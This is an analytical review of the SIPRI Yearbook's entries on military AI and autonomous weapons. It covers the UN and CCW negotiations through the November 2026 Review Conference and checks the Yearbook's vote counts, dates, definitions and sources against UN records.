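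António Guterres, the secretary-general, published the resulting report in June 2025. Governments saw opportunities in faster and more accurate operations, and risks in less time for targeting decisions, unintended escalation and loss of human control. Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and recommended a dedicated process on military AI. The Assembly responded in December by scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026.

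Bruun and colleagues note that 31 of the 49 submissions came from member states, whereas 73 states had contributed to a similar report on LAWS in 2024. They infer that governments have a stronger capacity to address AWS, or at least more developed positions. This is plausible after a decade of talks in Geneva, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Palayer and Bruun write that the LAWS report drew 58 submissions from those 73 or more countries, so some must have been joint papers, and the comparable figures are 31 and 58 submissions.

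### Whether the new forums compete

Palayer and Bruun end the 2025 chapter by asking whether these efforts will become "complementary or competing processes". Their founders intended them to be complementary. REAIM's organizers did not want to duplicate the GGE's work, and the Assembly's resolution on military AI left LAWS to other processes. Russia nevertheless voted against that resolution, partly because it thought more initiatives would fragment the talks.

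The 2026 edition, which covers 2025, reports that 96 states attended the first UN consultations on AWS in New York in May. Many welcomed the chance to discuss the use of such weapons by police and their spread to armed groups, but most still considered the CCW the best forum for the time being. The General Assembly's resolution on LAWS that December encouraged further exchanges but did not schedule any. Bruun and colleagues conclude that governments were waiting for the GGE to finish. The new forums had therefore not drawn states away from Geneva, and the risk of relying on a single process remained.

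### Civilian AI

All three editions also cover civilian AI, which takes up about nine of the 23 pages in 2026. Civilian AI matters for security because people could use advanced models to develop biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation. Boulanin describes the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 states, including China and the United States, recognized that the most advanced AI required international cooperation. Palayer and Bruun report that 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The third, in Paris in February 2025, was renamed the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to access, sustainability and economic benefits. Bruun and colleagues report that this disappointed people who had wanted commitments on advanced AI, while others approved because they thought earlier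 summits had neglected existing problems such as bias and energy use. Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States signed the final declaration.

The editions also cover regulation in the European Union (EU), China and the United States, and UN plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The UN panel and dialogue deal only with non-military uses, and the EU's AI Act exempts products designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Bruun and colleagues note that this separation between civilian and military AI weakened in October 2025, when the European Commission made defence one of 11 priority sectors in a strategy to promote the use of AI. Other parts of this coverage, such as EU plans for workforce skills and computing centres, are much less closely related to peace and security.

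### The events of 2026

Bruun and colleagues expected 2026 to be "a defining year" because the GGE's mandate was ending and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference would decide what, if anything, came next. For military AI more broadly, they give only the planned dates of the third REAIM summit, which its organizers had postponed from September 2025 to February 2026, and of the Geneva exchanges in June.

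Le Poidevin (2026) reported on 4 September 2026, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that American and Russian opposition had cast doubt on whether the GGE would reach an agreement. The group still adopted a report that month, but Løvold (2026) calls it "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

The Review Conference opened on 16 November. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), published that day, correctly predicted a dispute over whether to start negotiating binding rules. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the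 campaign's count of supporters at the midpoint of the conference.

Løvold describes how the proposal changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening delegations had put its main provisions in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, under the text, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

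Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. He blames both the United States and Russia, but the specific objections he reports from the final night are Russian. Other coverage supports his description of the outcome. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 because Russia blocked formal negotiations.

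The agreed task, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", goes slightly further than the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of one. But any state can still block the instrument's adoption or keep it from being binding, so the conference postponed the decision that Bruun and colleagues had expected to define the year. Negotiators told NPR that the compromise was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function. Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues had already named the General Assembly and a separate process outside the UN as the alternatives.

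## How accurate and complete the record is

Readers can check much of what the entries report, because the UN publishes its voting records and most of its disarmament papers. The General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS are a useful test, since three editions cover them and readers who want to know whether support for regulation is growing will look for the votes.

### The votes on the LAWS resolutions

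The Yearbook does not give a consistent series of UN votes, because it has a committee vote for 2023, no figures for 2024 and a plenary vote for 2025. Other sources have the missing votes. The UN library's records of the resolutions, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), give the plenary votes for those two years. The United Nations press release *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* gives the committee vote for 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives both votes for 2025.

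The table shows votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | In the Yearbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Committee vote only |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Neither |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Plenary vote only |

Between 2023 and 2025, votes in favour fell from 164 to 156 in the committee but rose from 152 to 164 in the plenary. Neither trend means much, because most of the difference is due to attendance. In the plenary, 26 members did not take part in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. In all six votes, 90 to 93 per cent of the states taking part voted in favour, with abstentions counted as taking part. Support was therefore about level, as the Yearbook's matching figures of 164 suggest, but those figures match only by coincidence.

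Individual governments' positions changed more than the vote totals did. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025, while Israel abstained on the first two and voted against the third. Bruun and colleagues report both changes and suggest that the likely reasons included the new US administration, geopolitical tensions and objections to the text.

The entries miss some other changes in how countries voted. India voted against the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In 2025 it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted in favour in the 2023 plenary but abstained a year later, according to the list of 15 abstentions in *United Nations*, a news item from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Of these six, only Poland abstained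 again in 2025. A survey of the year should mention that six countries in Russia's neighbourhood, one of them at war with it, withdrew their support for a resolution on weapons.

The resolutions also asked for different things. The first requested a report and the second set up consultations, but the third called on the parties to the CCW Convention to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Reaching Critical Will lists separate votes on 11 paragraphs of the third resolution. The paragraph about negotiations passed in the plenary by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, twice as many as on the whole resolution. Some of the gap between those 138 votes and the 164 for the whole resolution is again due to attendance, since fewer states voted on single paragraphs. Even so, 138 is a better measure of support for negotiations than 164, and the 2026 edition does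 not include it.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the next figure in the series, from the vote of late October 2026. This was a committee vote, so the comparable figure is 156.

### Dates, mandates and counts

Palayer and Bruun write that the First Committee adopted the first resolution on military AI on 24 December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. That was the plenary vote, as the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) shows. The committee had voted on 6 November, by 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations press release that Palayer and Bruun cite for their figures, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The mistake does little harm to comparisons, since the 167 votes that the 2026 edition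 reports for the following year's resolution are also from the plenary.

The number of co-sponsors is more misleading. Palayer and Bruun report 21 co-sponsors for the 2024 resolution, but the Dutch representative told the committee there were more than 60. The lower number probably comes from the draft as first submitted, because governments can add their names later. Bruun and colleagues count 66 for the 2025 resolution, besides the Netherlands and South Korea, so anyone comparing the two editions would think support had tripled in a year, when it had barely changed.

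The most consequential error is in the 2024 edition. Boulanin writes that the GGE had 20 days over two years to complete its work and should report in time for a Review Conference scheduled for December 2025. Both later editions give the group three years, from 2024 to 2026, and cite the same paragraph of the same UN document as Boulanin. The group did meet for ten days in 2024 and ten in 2025, so Boulanin may have mistaken the days already allotted for the whole mandate. A diplomat or campaigner relying on the 2024 edition would have expected the Review Conference 11 months before its actual date of November 2026.

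A much smaller error is that a footnote in the 2026 edition cites Boulanin's 2024 entry by one of its subheadings instead of its title.

Official records and reports by specialist monitors also contain errors. The UN library's record of the General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, which is almost certainly a cataloguing error, since Russia voted against the text and China abstained. For the committee's 2025 vote on military AI, Reaching Critical Will gives 163 in favour, while Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166. The Yearbook's errors are similarly ordinary, and none affects its account of what governments argued.

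### The Yearbook's definition

In the 2025 edition, Palayer and Bruun write that AWS are "commonly characterized" as able to select and engage targets without human intervention. In the 2026 edition, Bruun and colleagues use the same phrase but say that the weapons can "identify, select and engage" targets. States were disputing that year whether to include "identify", and the same chapter reports two pages later that most of them did not want it. The 2026 edition therefore presents a minority's wording as the common one.

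Usage has varied, and three consecutive editions have treated wordings with four, two and three functions as the usual definition. Boulanin thought that the chair's four-part formula of 2023 reflected the most frequently used working definition. The best evidence supports the two-function wording, "select and engage". Palayer and Bruun report that most states supported it and that the ICRC and many governments had used it for years.

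Bruun and colleagues give no reason or source for the new wording, and SIPRI's web summary of their chapter kept "select and engage". They probably did not mean to take a side, since they explain both positions fairly. But a government that wants a narrow instrument could quote their opening definition as evidence of common usage, and a reader could apply it to a particular weapon without realizing that most delegations would use a broader test.

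The 2027 edition may have an agreed text to quote. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining LAWS, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by Geo News. "Defining" may be too strong a word, because the GGE had been working on a "working characterization", a term that let states discuss rules without first settling a legal definition.

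### Sources and the authors' part in the talks

The sources for the GGE's sessions changed between editions. For the 2023 sessions, Boulanin relies mainly on the UN's video recordings and usually gives the timestamps. A reader can check, for example, that Russia called accountability a matter for each state by listening to three minutes of the sixth meeting. In the next edition, six of the eleven footnotes on the GGE cite the *CCW Report*, the campaigners' newsletter. Those six footnotes support most of what Palayer and Bruun write about the positions of particular countries, including Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom, which opposed strict limits.

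The newsletter is a reasonable source for such statements. Its editors attend the meetings, publish within days and name the countries, so a misquoted delegation can object. It is weaker evidence for the mood of a meeting or the size of a majority, because a campaigner's hopes can affect the estimate. In their account of the 2024 talks, Palayer and Bruun say that most states supported "select and engage", but the footnote leads to an issue from March 2023, before those talks took place.

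Bruun and colleagues use the newsletter less, in two of fifteen footnotes on the GGE. But their evidence for an important finding, that Israel and the United States initially accepted a compromise on the word "lethal", is an editorial in the *CCW Report*. A recording or a written statement would have been worth citing as well. They cite nothing for the list of countries on each side of the dispute over "identify".

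SIPRI's researchers also take part in the debate they describe. They speak at side events in Geneva and write policy reports for the governments that negotiate there. When Bruun and colleagues describe the two-tiered approach, they cite the GGE's 2023 report and a SIPRI study by Bruun on how to put that approach into practice. The Swedish government provides a large part of SIPRI's funding, and Sweden was one of the 42 countries that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate.

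This involvement has clear benefits. Few outsiders could have written Boulanin's account of the complaints at the first REAIM summit. The entries still present the arguments against new rules. Boulanin clearly explains the American and British objections of 2023, for instance.

The authors' sympathies are easier to see in what they count as success. Palayer and Bruun write that the lack of a shared definition was "unsurprisingly, a great disappointment to many", and Bruun and colleagues write of "growing pressure for the GGE to succeed". By success they mean agreement on the elements of an instrument. A government that considers existing law sufficient would not see a year without new text as a failure, and might describe the same meetings as useful exchanges about how to apply the law. The authors report that view as one of the positions in the talks but do not use it to judge the results.

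### What the entries leave out

The largest omission is the weapons themselves, since the section on AWS in the 2026 edition does not discuss any particular weapon or battlefield. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, attributes the demand for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise treats the Geneva talks as an attempt to set rules for drones as well as "killer robots". However, news reports often call drones autonomous without addressing whether a person chose the target. An annual survey by specialists could help readers tell which drones are autonomous, but the recent entries do not cover this.

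National programmes are almost as hard to find. Human Rights Watch (2024), which supports a treaty, lists the countries that opposed the first LAWS resolution or abstained in the plenary, and says that five of them, China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, had been investing heavily in military AI and related technologies to develop autonomous weapons. Boulanin lists the same five among the states that opposed the resolution or abstained in the committee, and notes that some of the states on his list had also resisted new rules in Geneva. He does not discuss what any of them was building, so readers cannot judge whether their votes protected existing programmes.

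The 2026 chapter also omits the General Assembly's vote on 1 December 2025 to demand that humans keep control and oversight of the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bruun and colleagues report that Guterres had urged nuclear-armed states to make a similar commitment, but not that most of them then opposed this resolution. The omission is odd because they take their other voting figures for that day from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which mentions the nuclear resolution in its first paragraph.

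Two other regular publications fill some of these gaps. The *United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* lists each resolution's sponsors and its votes at both stages. It is the better source for a series like the one above, but as a UN publication it rarely explains why talks failed or which governments were responsible. The *CCW Report* gives far more detail about who spoke and what they said, and includes frank opinions. It appears during and after each session, so readers have to work out how a position developed over several years. SIPRI's entries are shorter than either and connect one year's dispute with the last, which is their main advantage for a newcomer.

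Later entries cite earlier ones more regularly than most other sources do. Palayer and Bruun begin by citing Boulanin's entry from the year before for their account of the previous decade. This keeps the chapters short, but a mistake can pass from one edition to the next if nobody checks the original UN document. Outside SIPRI, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has quoted the 2014 entry on its website.

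Press coverage of AI in the 2025 edition tended to draw on remarks about nuclear weapons by Dan Smith, then SIPRI's director, which SIPRI's press release took from his introduction to the Yearbook. Smith warned that AI and other technologies speed up decisions in a crisis, and so raise the risk that a nuclear war will begin through miscommunication, misunderstanding or a technical accident. The AI chapter in the same edition does not make this argument or provide evidence for it. Palayer and Bruun mention nuclear weapons there only in passing, chiefly to report that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had reiterated the need for human control over the decision to use them. News stories that credit the Yearbook with a warning about AI and nuclear war are therefore quoting Smith's own assessment.
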